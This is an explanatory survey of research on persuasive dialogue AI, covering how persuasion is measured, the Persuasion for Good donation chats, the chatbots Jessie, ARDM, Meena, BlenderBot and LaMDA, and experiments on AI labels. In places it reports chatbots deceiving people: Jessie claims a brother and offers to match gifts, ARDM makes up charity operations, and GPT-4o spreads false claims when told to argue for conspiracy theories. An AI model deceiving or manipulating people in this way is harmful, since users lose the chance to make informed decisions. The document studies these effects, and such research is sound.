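# Persuasive conversational AI and the research that larger transformer models made possible

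## Dialogue models, transformers and how persuasion is measured

An open-domain dialogue model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is an AI system that can hold a conversation on any subject. Experiments show that these systems can change what people believe and do, at least when people agree to talk to one. How persuasive these conversations are is a separate question from how often they happen and whose interests they serve. Most experiments pay people to take part, so they can measure how much a conversation changes someone's beliefs or behavior, but not how many people would have had it unpaid or who would have been running the chatbot.

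### How a model writes a reply

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Tokens are short words or fragments of longer ones. If someone types that they would like to give to a charity but don't trust it with their money, the software runs the model on that message, picks one of the likelier tokens and adds it to the end of the text. It then runs the model again on the longer text, and repeats this until the model produces a token that marks the end of the reply. Many recent models also write working notes in this way before the reply begins.

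The model's input contains the conversation so far and usually an instruction from whoever runs the system, which the person chatting normally doesn't see. In persuasion experiments, researchers use that instruction to tell the model which side to argue. The instruction can be simple. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) gave some of their models no guidance on method beyond "Be as persuasive as you can".

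Most current language models are transformers, a neural-network design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017 for machine translation. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers. At each layer, an operation called attention updates a token's numbers using those of the tokens around it, giving more weight to the most relevant ones. The word "bank" starts with the same numbers in "the river burst its bank" and "she opened an account at the bank", but after a few layers the numbers differ because "river" has influenced one list and "account" the other. Attention processes the words of a text in parallel rather than one after another, as older networks did, which made it practical to train much larger models. It also lets an objection from five messages ago directly influence the next word of a reply, provided the objection still fits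 in the context window, the most text the model can take in at once.

Those lists of numbers are the model's language representation, which encodes text and its meaning. Some transformers, such as Google's BERT from 2018, mainly produce representations that other software uses to classify text, for instance to label a sentence as friendly or hostile. OpenAI's GPT models, which began the same year, use their representations to predict the next token, so they can write.

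### Pretraining, post-training and scale

A model learns in stages. In pretraining, it repeatedly predicts the next token in a text, and after each prediction the training software adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to make the correct token slightly more likely. Developers can use a great deal of text because nobody has to label it; the correct answers are already in it. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) puts the amount at hundreds of billions of words or more. A good deal of that text consists of people trying to persuade other people.

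After pretraining, a language model continues text, so it may respond to a question with five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Later training, called post-training, shapes its behaviour. Developers may train it on example conversations, or score its replies and adjust it so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The score can reward helpfulness, but it can also reward changing someone's mind. Jones and Bergen trace persuasive behaviour in a model to three possible origins: examples in the pretraining text, direct reward in later training, and an instruction to persuade, which any user can give.

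Model scale means the size of a model and the amount of computation used to train it. In the 2025 experiment by Hackenburg and his co-authors, the smallest model had half a billion parameters and the largest with a published size had 405 billion. The larger model took about 5,000 times as much computation to train, based on a common estimate of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. The researchers then trained most of the openly available models on the same 100,000 sample conversations so that each could hold an open-ended discussion. These conversations contained very little text compared with the 15 trillion tokens already used to train the largest of those models.

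A dialogue model is open-domain because of the breadth it gains from pretraining. A program built to book restaurant tables needs a date, a time and a number of guests, and it cannot handle a caller who wants to argue about immigration. An open-domain model has no such list of slots to fill. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) studied belief in conspiracy theories by letting each participant name a theory, which the model then argued about.

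### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

Persuasion, in the broad sense common in this research, is changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or actions through communication. Jones and Bergen add that the person must be able, at least in principle, to resist. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides persuasion into rational persuasion, which offers evidence and argument, and manipulation, which exploits biases or misrepresents information. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) uses "persuasion" only for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) uses it more broadly, to include deception, relationship-building and hijacking attention. So two writers can disagree about how persuasive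 AI is because they are measuring different things.

A chatbot collecting money for a flood appeal could use rational persuasion, giving an accurate account of what ten pounds buys and leaving the decision to the person. It could instead manipulate the person by working on their guilt about having a dry house; *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) uses a guilt-tripping request for a donation as an example of manipulation. It could also invent a donor who will double every gift made before midnight, which is deception, a form of manipulation that works by planting a false belief. Or it could coerce the person by threatening to send their private messages to their employer. Coercion makes the consequences of refusing worse without misrepresenting the facts, and *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) draws the same distinction for AI agents that influence one another.

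A workable short definition of manipulation is influence that deceives people or bypasses their judgement. Philosophers have found it hard to do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts the main theories into those that see manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure, and each misses something. Nagging and peer pressure are about as hidden as a brass band, yet most people call them manipulative. Graphic pictures of what smoking does work on feeling more than argument, and it is far from obvious that they manipulate anyone. (Lawmakers have their own definitions, some of which also require significant harm.)

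Lying is usually understood to require a belief and an intention, and it is disputed whether a language model has either. Jones and Bergen avoid this problem by judging behaviour. They call deception strategic if a system gives true answers under one set of instructions or rewards and false ones under another, whatever is happening inside it.

### A chatbot that makes only true statements

In a hypothetical example, a city is about to vote on closing its main street to cars, and a chatbot's operator wants the closure to pass. When a resident asks about the plan, the chatbot correctly replies that the air got cleaner in three cities that did the same, but leaves out the fact that shop takings fell in two of them.

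El-Sayed and colleagues' definitions don't settle this case. The chatbot supplies relevant facts, as a rational persuader does, but omitting facts can also misrepresent a situation and lead to a worse decision. Jones and Bergen cite the selective use of facts as an example where there may be "no bright line". *RCMN* (2026), a study of misleading public discourse, offers a more usable test. It compares the interpretation a message encourages with the one the full evidence supports, regardless of whether each sentence is true, and the chatbot fails it.

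A reply that fails that test is misleading. Whether it is manipulative depends a great deal on what the resident knows about the speaker. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, publishes a document on how its models should behave, which rules out creating false impressions through "technically true statements" or "selective emphasis". It also says that a persuasive essay written at a user's request is not a lie, since both parties know what it is. Similarly, if the chatbot's first message identifies it as the closure campaign's, the resident knows to ask what the other side would reply, and a one-sided list is ordinary advocacy. Presenting the chatbot as a neutral guide to the vote makes the same list manipulative, even if every sentence is accurate, because the resident takes the selection for the whole picture and has no reason to look for the rest. Disclosure isn't always enough, since a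 declared advocate can still leave out something that no resident would think to ask about.

Selective use of accurate arguments can increase belief in a conspiracy theory, though by less than arguments that may include falsehoods. Costello and colleagues instructed OpenAI's GPT-4o to argue for a conspiracy theory, and belief in it rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. When they told the model to use only accurate arguments, belief rose by 4.55 points. Part of the difference came from conversations in which the model declined to argue for the theory and often ended up arguing against it. Automated fact-checking still rated 5.9% of the model's claims false, down from 22.8% without the accuracy instruction. But belief also rose by about five points in the quarter of conversations where the model's claims were most accurate.

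Persuaders seem to make false statements when they are free to, rather than relying on misleading ones alone. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) examined 3,563 conversations in which humans or language models tried to talk someone into an answer, and only 51 contained misleading statements but no false ones. The judges also agreed less about which statements were misleading than about anything else they labelled, so a rule against misleading statements would be hard to enforce.

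Most persuasion experiments measure how far opinions moved, which does not separate honest argument from trickery. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) therefore counted a model's manipulative cues separately from the changes in people's beliefs and behaviour. Using more of these cues was not consistently associated with greater success in changing what people believed or did.

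### How an experiment measures persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used the now-standard design. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned them a conversation partner, they chatted for a median of 14 minutes, and they rated the proposal again. A control group talked with ChatGPT about a neutral, non-political subject.

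Random assignment lets researchers make causal claims. If people chose for themselves whether to debate a chatbot, those who did might be more curious or more open to changing their minds, and statistical adjustment could not fully remove that difference. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. Uneven dropout between the groups can undo this balance, so careful studies report how many people left and check whether the result still holds.

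People's ratings drift when they answer the same survey question twice. They may have seen the news in between, or just feel agreeable after a pleasant chat. The same drift occurs in the group that has the control conversation, so subtracting that group's change removes it.

Suppose, to invent some figures, that average agreement in the treated group rises from 40 to 52. In the control group it rises from 40 to 42. The persuasive effect is

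(52 − 40) − (42 − 40) = 10 percentage points.

Looking only at the treated group would have given a result of 12. The result is an average, so it could mean that everybody moved ten points, or that half the group moved twenty and the rest didn't move. It doesn't mean that 10% of people switched sides. A different random split would have given a slightly different figure, so researchers report a 95% confidence interval around it, perhaps 8 to 12 here. The method they use would produce an interval containing the true effect in 95 of 100 repetitions.

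In good studies, researchers also preregister their work by publicly filing their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. With enough outcomes and subgroups, some result will look impressive by chance, and the record shows which comparisons the researchers had planned. Costello and colleagues had not planned their comparison of more and less accurate conversations, and they label it as after the fact, so it deserves a bit less weight than their main results.

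The other common unit is the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance between one person's rating and the group's average. If the ratings in the invented example had a standard deviation of 25 points, the effect would be 10 ÷ 25, or 0.4 standard deviations. This unit lets researchers compare studies that used different scales, but the result depends on how much the ratings vary. In one experiment, Costello and colleagues found that conversations arguing against a conspiracy theory lowered belief by 12.1 points, or 1.06 standard deviations. The second figure is so large because participants had picked theories they were unsure about, so their first ratings were close together, with a standard deviation of only about 11 points. On a subject that divided people more widely, with a standard deviation of 25 points, the same change would be just under half a standard deviation.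 Costello and colleagues also report the change as 22%, because belief started at 55 points and 12.1 is 22% of 55.

Effects from different studies are comparable only if the control groups did comparable things. Costello and colleagues used no control conversation because people in earlier experiments who chatted about something unrelated hardly changed their beliefs. Some studies add a group that reads a static message, a single persuasive text with no chance to reply. In large trials, conversation has persuaded people more than static messages have. In Akbulut and colleagues' study of 10,101 participants, the control group read information cards that favored one side. If such cards had raised agreement from 40 to 48 in the invented example, and people still ended at 52 after the conversation, the reported effect would have been 4 points instead of 10.

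## The charity-donation dialogues of 2019 and the first transformer persuaders

To build a persuasive chatbot in 2019, researchers first needed examples of people persuading one another. For *Persuasion for Good*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) collected 1,017 such conversations on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In each, one worker tried to persuade another to give part of their pay to the charity Save the Children. The researchers assigned the roles at random. Persuaders got tips on strategy with sample sentences, while persuadees knew only that they would be discussing a charity. After ten or more turns, both privately entered the amount they wanted to give.

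Of the 1,017 persuadees, 545 donated. The study had no control group, so this figure doesn't show how many donated because of the dialogue. Some would presumably have given in response to a request on a web form.

### Ten strategies, and who gave

Four research assistants labelled the persuaders' sentences in 300 of the conversations, using ten persuasion strategies plus categories for non-persuasive sentences such as greetings. The table shows coefficients from a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. A positive coefficient means that the strategy was associated with more donations, and a negative one means that it was associated with fewer.

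| Strategy | What the persuader does | Association with giving |
|---|---|---|
| Logical appeal | Argues that a donation will make a real difference | 0.06 |
| Emotion appeal | Tries to arouse empathy, anger or guilt | 0.03 |
| Credibility appeal | Cites the charity's record or website | −0.11 |
| Foot-in-the-door | Asks for a little first, then for more | 0.06 |
| Self-modelling | Offers to donate too | −0.02 |
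| Personal story | Describes someone's experience of giving or of getting help | 0.36 |
| Donation information | Explains how the donation works | 0.31 (significant) |
| Source-related inquiry | Asks if the persuadee knows the charity | 0.11 |
| Task-related inquiry | Asks what the persuadee thinks of it | −0.004 |
| Personal-related inquiry | Asks about the persuadee's own life | 0.02 |

In one labelled conversation, the persuadee asks whether the persuader is connected with the charity. The persuader answers, "No, but i want to donate some amount from this survey" (self-modelling), and adds that the research team will pass the money on (donation information). The persuader then says that if the persuadee gives the full 30 cents, "i will have no moral right to donate less" (self-modelling). The persuadee mentions running a small aid organisation in the Philippines, where a little money does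 a lot. The persuader agrees that small amounts matter in poor countries, and they both give everything. The research assistants labelled the persuader's remark about small amounts foot-in-the-door. The label fits the sentence only loosely, although the persuader had earlier asked for only a small percentage.

Donation information was the only strategy with a statistically significant association with giving. Clear instructions may make it easier to donate, but people who have already decided to give are also more likely to ask how donating works, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. With ten strategies tested at the 5% level, there is also a roughly 40% chance that at least one would appear significant even if none mattered. Personal stories had a slightly larger coefficient, but persuaders rarely told them, so the estimate was very uncertain.

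The persuadee's character was more clearly associated with giving. Everyone had filled in questionnaires on personality, values and decision-making before the conversation. Agreeable people and those who put a high moral value on caring for others were more likely to donate to the children's charity. Age, benevolence and a rational decision-making style had weaker associations with donating.

Wang and colleagues wanted to use these traits to choose a strategy for each person. Emotional appeals seemed to work better on extraverts, for example, and personal questions on people who scored high on neuroticism. But they tested 50 pairings of a strategy with one of the five main personality traits, and two or three would look significant by chance. They had only 252 people, and they warn against reading much into the results.

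What people promised in the chat was a poor guide to what they gave. Of 236 persuadees who agreed to donate, 88 gave nothing and 22 gave less than they had promised. (The paper puts these groups at 43% and 11%, which doesn't match a total of 236.)

### A chatbot assembled from parts

Wang and colleagues used the labelled sentences to train a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. It used the words of a sentence, the persuadee's previous message, the position in the conversation and a few other features to choose a label, and it was right 74.8% of the time. Always answering "no strategy" would have been right about 40% of the time. On a score that gives rare and common strategies equal weight, the classifier reached 59.6%.

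To use persuasive strategies rather than just recognise them, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built a working chatbot called Jessie, described in *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues*. It needed three components. The first was a classifier that sorted each message from the user into one of 14 types, such as agreeing to donate or asking about the charity. It was right 62% of the time, and 84.1% after the researchers added hand-written rules. The second component chose what type of message to send next, following a fixed agenda: a greeting, some questions, then the appeals in the same order for everybody, starting with credibility and ending with a personal story. If the user agreed to give, it asked how much, and then whether they would consider giving more.

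The third component produced the words. It used templates for questions. For appeals, it searched the 2019 conversations for a moment when a persuadee had written something similar to the user's latest message, and reused what the human persuader had said next.

This approach was fragile because, even at 84.1% accuracy, the classifier would misclassify at least one message in about 80% of ten-message conversations, assuming its errors were independent. Reusing human sentences also meant that Jessie could offer to match a donation, or recall that it and its brother had replaced birthday gifts with gifts to charity. These statements were deceptive coming from a program, though a person might make them truthfully.

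### GPT-2 on both sides of the conversation

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) removed the labels, the agenda and the templates in *Alternating Recurrent Dialog Model with Large-scale Pre-trained Language Models*. They called their system ARDM, and a follow-up paper, *A Tailored Pre-Training Model for Task-Oriented Dialog Generation* (2020), calls it the Alternating Roles Dialog Model. It used two copies of GPT-2, one for each speaker, because persuaders and persuadees write differently. Each copy had 117 million parameters, and later models had thousands of times as many.

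Call the user's first message u₁, the system's reply s₁, and so on up to turn T. ARDM assigns the whole conversation, d, the probability

p(d) = ∏ₜ p_u(uₜ | all earlier messages) × p_s(sₜ | all earlier messages and uₜ)

The symbol ∏ denotes the product of the terms for turns 1 to T. The user model supplies p_u and the system model supplies p_s, and each message's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Training adjusts both models to make real conversations more probable. This requires only the text, so training could also use the 717 unlabelled conversations.

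When a person chats with the trained system, it works as follows:

1. The user model reads the person's message and stores the results of its attention calculations in a memory. These are lists of numbers, called keys and values, that let later tokens find and use information from earlier ones.
2. The system model reads the memory and writes the reply, with the software picking each token at random from the likeliest ones, those that together account for 90% of the probability. The model adds its own keys and values to the memory.
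3. The user model reads the next message with the whole conversation in memory.

The two models share no parameters, so the memory is the only link between them. To predict replies well, the user model has to store each message in a form that the system model can use. This replaces Jessie's classifier, which sorted messages into 14 types.

Wu and colleagues tested the two-model design most directly on conversations about finding a restaurant. ARDM scored 26.2 on BLEU, which measures word overlap with human-written replies, while a single GPT-2 scored 21.8. With half the training data, ARDM still scored 25.9.

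On the donation task, ARDM had a perplexity of 10.1, against 19.9 for TransferTransfo, a chatbot design based on GPT-2's predecessor. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and 10.1 means that ARDM was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. Some of the gap between the models may be due to GPT-2 being a better starting point than its predecessor, rather than to ARDM's use of two GPT-2 models.

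Fourteen people then chatted with the systems ten times each and preferred ARDM in 65.3% of their ratings. On average, they said they would give 81 cents after talking to ARDM, 50% more than the 54 cents they said they would give after talking to TransferTransfo. The paper gives the increase as 27%, apparently from the difference of 27 cents. The study compared the chatbots only with each other, without a control group or a human persuader, and the evaluators said what they would give but did not have to give it. In the 2019 conversations, more than a third of the people who agreed to donate then gave nothing.

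ARDM's sample dialogues are fluent, but some of the best lines come from human persuaders. In one dialogue, it mentions 1,000 children killed or injured in Syria in the first two months of 2018, almost word for word what a persuader had written in Wang and colleagues' data. Its other replies sometimes repeat what it has just said when a user asks for more detail, or contain made-up claims, such as a Save the Children operation for a hurricane in Hawaii. Despite these flaws, Wu and colleagues worried about how easy the system was to train, and warned that others could use such systems for sales, harassment or scams.

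These systems are now obsolete, but the donation dialogues stayed in use longer. *Seamlessly Integrating Factual Information and Social Content with Persuasive Dialogue* (2022) describes a later chatbot that drew on them. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking to an AI increased donations to Save the Children more than three times as much as talking to a professional canvasser did, with both increases measured against a neutral chat.

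### When people knew, or suspected, that Jessie was a bot

Shi and colleagues built the chatbot Jessie for an experiment with 790 people, who each earned $2 and could donate as much of it as they liked. About half saw the name "Jessie" in front of every message, and the rest saw "Jessie (bot)". Overall, 45% donated, slightly below the 54% in the conversations between humans, though these were separate studies with different participants.

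The "(bot)" label hardly changed whether people thought Jessie was human. Of those who saw it at least ten times, 36.1% still thought they had talked to a human, compared with 34.3% of those who saw only the name. Shi and colleagues concluded that donations depended on whether people believed Jessie was human, regardless of the label. Those who did had about 55% higher odds of donating. People who saw only the name and suspected a bot were the least likely to donate. Personal questions, such as whether the user had children, also worked better on people who thought a human was asking.

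When the researchers dropped everyone whose belief didn't match the label, the bot label did reduce the odds of a donation, by about 40%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the labels were assigned at random but belief in them was not, and the researchers asked about belief only after the conversation. A bad conversation could therefore have caused both the suspicion and the refusal to give. One participant decided that Jessie was a bot because it "wouldn't take my answer and kept asking repeatedly", which is how a classifier error would look to a participant. Dropping the mismatches leaves about two-thirds of the people who saw the bot label but only one-third of those who saw the plain name, and that third probably includes the most trusting people and the smoothest chats.

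### Newer evidence on AI labels

Later experiments mostly find that telling people a message comes from an AI does little to reduce its effect. Some older results seem to conflict with this. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people rated the same text as less persuasive when it was labeled as coming from an AI rather than a human. But how persuasive people think an argument is can differ from how much it persuades them.

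Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o about one of four policies. They told some participants that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Support for the policies rose by 9.74 points on average. Almost everyone who saw the AI label believed it, but it changed the rise in support by 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). The one exception was among older people, who responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

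Conversations give similar results. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue against the doubtful beliefs of 955 people. They introduced it to some as an AI and to others as an expert, and found no significant difference. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people and a flattering chatbot. A plain AI notice had no measurable effect. Stronger warnings about the flattery made people trust the chatbot less, but had limited effect on how much its advice swayed them.

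Labels have a larger effect when they are on images than on written arguments. In the two experiments of *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on posts with AI-generated images lowered belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. This makes sense, since an AI-generated picture of a flood isn't evidence that the flood happened, while an argument about drug prices can be sound even if an AI wrote it.

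Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) report the main contrary result in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*. Their chatbot argued against conspiracy theories about COVID-19, and it lowered belief nearly twice as much when they presented it as a human, for example a journalist, as when they presented it as an AI. People may well care more about who is talking when the subject is their health. But Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, roughly a third of those told that the chatbot was one. Shi and colleagues' result has the same problem. The excluded people had similar initial beliefs, ages and education to the rest, which helps but doesn't show that they would have been as easy to persuade. Boissin and colleagues kept such doubters in their main analysis.

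Labelling a chatbot as AI often has no effect because people already know what they are talking to. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults chat with a bot that argued for a policy. Even without a label, at least 98% said afterwards that they had talked to an AI, and almost 30% of the unlabelled group remembered seeing a label. Agreement with the policy rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent one.

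A third group saw the same label together with the chatbot's instructions, which were to argue for the policy using facts and evidence and to hide that this was its goal. Their agreement rose by only 6.3 points. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had told every group that the chat was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, so the sponsor's identity alone can't explain the smaller rise. Learning the goal, the method or the instruction to hide the goal could each have caused it, and the experiment didn't test these separately. If the concealment put people off, a campaign with more innocent-looking instructions would lose less of its persuasive effect by publishing them. But participants had to stay for at least two rounds of chat, and outside a paid study some people would read the instructions and leave.

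## Meena, BlenderBot and LaMDA: what larger models made possible for research on conversation

The chatbots in the donation experiments could discuss little besides one charity. In January 2020, Google researchers presented Meena, a chatbot that people could talk to about anything. Facebook's BlenderBot followed that April, and Google's LaMDA in January 2022. None of the three was designed to persuade, but a persuasion experiment requires a chatbot that still makes sense after ten turns, wherever the participant takes the conversation. Their developers measured how much of that ability comes from size alone.

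### Meena, and whether better prediction makes better conversation

In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) trained Meena, a transformer with 2.6 billion parameters, on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. The training had one aim, which was to lower the model's perplexity. If a test text has N tokens, and the model gives the i-th token the probability pᵢ based on everything before it, then

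perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10. So does a model that gives one correct token a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/50, because perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of these probabilities. A perfect predictor would score 1. The best version of Meena scored 10.2, but this can't be compared with ARDM's 10.1 on the donation dialogues, because the models split text into different tokens and people raising money for one charity are easier to predict than people chatting about anything.

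Perplexity can be computed without human judges, but other automatic scores had been poor guides to how good people found a conversation. Adiwardana and colleagues therefore also asked crowd workers whether each reply made sense in context and, if so, whether it was specific to that context. In reply to "I love tennis", "That's nice" makes sense but would fit dozens of other remarks, while "Me too, I can't get enough of Roger Federer!" is specific. The sensibleness and specificity average (SSA) is the mean of the percentage of replies judged sensible and the percentage judged specific.

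The second question, whether a reply is specific, stops a chatbot from scoring well with dull replies. The researchers made a bot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Judges found 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for Microsoft's DialoGPT chatbot. But none of the dull bot's replies were specific, so its SSA was 35%, compared with 51% for DialoGPT.

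Crowd workers held 100 free conversations with each of several versions of Meena. Versions with lower perplexity had higher SSA. The relation was nearly linear, with perplexity accounting for 93% of the variation in SSA between versions (R² = 0.93). On a fixed set of 1,477 conversation openings, R² was 0.94. The version with the lowest perplexity reached an SSA of 72%, while people talking to each other scored 86%.

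The result is striking, but it comes from versions of one model that one team trained on one dataset. Adiwardana and colleagues didn't know whether the trend would continue at lower perplexities. The last seven points of Meena's 79% score came from filtering and a better way of choosing replies, not from better prediction.

### What size gave BlenderBot and LaMDA, and what it didn't

Facebook's team built BlenderBot in three sizes, with 90 million, 2.7 billion and 9.4 billion parameters. In *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) pretrained the models on 1.5 billion Reddit comments, then fine-tuned (further trained) them on about 460,000 messages from conversations in which crowd workers had shown personality, empathy or knowledge. Judges read pairs of conversations, one with BlenderBot and one with Meena, and chose the speaker they would rather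 talk to at length.

| BlenderBot version | Share of judgments preferring it to Meena |
|---|---|
| 2.7 billion parameters, pretraining only | 53% (not significant) |
| 2.7 billion, fine-tuned, no minimum reply length | 50% |
| 90 million, fine-tuned, replies of at least 20 tokens | 61% |
| 2.7 billion, fine-tuned, replies of at least 20 tokens | 75% |
| 9.4 billion, fine-tuned, replies of at least 20 tokens | 67% |

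The smallest BlenderBot model had about a thirtieth of Meena's parameters and was still preferred to it. Size did help, since the 2.7-billion-parameter model did better than the 90-million one. But the largest model was less engaging than the middle one, losing a direct comparison 56% to 44%, even though it predicted text better. So the close relation between perplexity and SSA doesn't extend to whether people want to keep talking.

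The comparison with Meena was a bit rough. Google had not released the model, so Roller and colleagues used its published conversations. Google had removed some toxic ones, which made Meena look better, and the people in them were Google employees who knew which chatbot they were testing.

Judges also compared the 2.7-billion-parameter model with human conversations, and preferred the model 49% of the time. Roller and colleagues warned against taking this at face value. The chats lasted 14 turns, began with "Hi!" and seldom got past small talk. In 100 of them the model wrote "Do you have" 110 times, while people talking to each other wrote it six times in the same number of messages. If the other person mentioned a dog, the model tended to write that it had one too, and it might later ask what pets they had. It could process only 128 tokens of the conversation at once, perhaps a hundred words.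 Meena had once produced a joke that horses go to "Hayvard", so the Facebook team asked BlenderBot about a pun on hay, Harvard and horses. BlenderBot wrote that it understood the pun, but its replies showed that it didn't.

Google trained LaMDA, with up to 137 billion parameters, on 1.56 trillion words of text. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) measured quality, safety and groundedness separately. Groundedness is the percentage of replies supported by an authoritative source, counting only replies that make claims about the outside world. Larger models scored higher on quality and groundedness, but size alone hardly improved safety, probably because the training text includes many unsafe remarks.

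Fine-tuning improved all three. Crowd workers rated thousands of replies, and the researchers trained LaMDA to predict those ratings for its own drafts. At each turn, the system wrote several candidate replies, discarded those it predicted to be unsafe and picked the one with the highest value of

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

This brought sensibleness to 92.3%. Thoppilan and colleagues estimated that pretraining alone might need a model several orders of magnitude larger to get there.

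Google researchers trained LaMDA to check facts with a search tool. When someone asked about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, the model's draft reply included the claim that she had inspired Miró, although Miró worked from 1918 to the late 1960s and Gascoigne's first solo exhibitions came in the early 1970s. LaMDA then ran two searches, found nothing to support the claim and replaced it with a fact from a museum's website, that Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arrangement. With the tool, known sources supported 73.2% of its replies that contained factual claims, though a source can be wrong or one-sided.

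All three systems are now obsolete. As of December 2026, the strongest public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. They can sustain long technical conversations and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Their developers still combine large-scale pretraining, further training on judgments of replies, and tools for looking things up, as LaMDA's developers did.

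### GPT-4 as the experimenter's accomplice

To test a different approach with Jessie, the donation chatbot, its makers would have had to rewrite its agenda and templates. With a large general model, a researcher can change the instructions instead. Social psychologists have long used confederates, people who play a scripted part in an experiment, but human confederates get tired, improvise and like some participants more than others. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) proposed replacing them with a language model as "a very well-trained confederate".

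They wanted to compare two theories. One is that arguments persuade better when they fit the listener. The other is that people change their minds more when they think hard about an argument, which having to answer it should make them do. In May 2024, 3,681 Americans took part in two experiments, one on immigration and one on political topics in schools. GPT-4 argued against each participant's own position in one of four ways:

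- A single generic message.
- A single message fitted to the participant's background and politics.
- A six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 gave arguments.
- A six-turn motivational interview, a counselling technique that uses questions to help people talk themselves into a change.

Control groups read or chatted about board games. The researchers expected tailored messages and conversations to be more persuasive, and the motivational interview to be the most persuasive. The messages and conversations generally moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, with no clear advantage for tailoring or conversation. The motivational interview was often the least effective and had no detectable effect on attitudes toward immigration.

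The design only works if GPT-4 varied what the researchers wanted to vary and kept the rest the same. To check, they converted each participant's text into 1,024 numbers representing its meaning and plotted the results. Texts from the same condition clustered together. They then had GPT-4o summarise each text's main argument in a sentence, and the summaries overlapped across conditions. So the presentation differed while the arguments stayed much the same. Checking human confederates this closely would take a lot of work. One flaw is that GPT-4 also had the participants' background details in the conversations, so comparing a conversation with the generic message does not isolate the effect of conversation.

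Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect only differences between conditions of about 1.5 points or more, so their results don't establish that conversation adds nothing to persuasion. In the later experiment with 77,000 people, Hackenburg and colleagues found that GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a static message. If the same proportion applied to effects of 2.5 to 4 points, the gain would be 1.0 to 1.6 points, and most of that range is below what the smaller study could reliably detect.

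### Checking 466,769 claims

Researchers used to be limited in what they could learn from transcripts because people had to read them. Four research assistants labelled 300 of the donation dialogues by hand, and Google's crowd workers checked 784 replies to measure LaMDA's groundedness. Hackenburg and colleagues, who had more than 91,000 conversations, used GPT-4o to find the fact-checkable claims and a version of it with web search to rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100.

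If a chatbot writes that rents rose by 9% last year and that this is unfair to young people, GPT-4o should count only the 9% rise as a claim, because unfairness can't be looked up. The search model then looks for the real figure and scores the claim. The two models did this for 466,769 claims. A person spending three minutes on each would need about 13 years of full-time work.

Professional fact-checkers checked a subset. Their counts of claims correlated with GPT-4o's at r = 0.87, and their accuracy ratings with the search model's at r = 0.84. High correlations can hide a constant error. If the model rated every claim ten points too high, r would stay the same, but many claims would cross the 50-point line above which the study counted them as accurate. Comparisons between two chatbots are therefore more reliable than the overall share of accurate claims. Even those comparisons could be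 wrong if the checker and one of the chatbots make the same factual errors, which is a real possibility when GPT-4o checks GPT-4o, though the web search presumably helps.

Models are less dependable when the label is a matter of interpretation. Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, measured agreement between a GPT-4 model and a person with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky guesses:

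κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement between the model and people was κ = 0.80 on whether the persuadee had given in and 0.33 on which strategy the persuader was using. People often disagree with each other about strategies too, so the low figure isn't entirely due to model error, but it is a reason to be careful with studies that use a model to sort arguments into logical and emotional ones.

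### Do simulated people respond like real ones?

Experiments with real people are slow and expensive, and it can be unethical to try the nastier techniques on them. Many researchers therefore test one language model's arguments on another that simulates a person with certain opinions. However, the second model's stated opinions may change in response to arguments that wouldn't persuade a real person.

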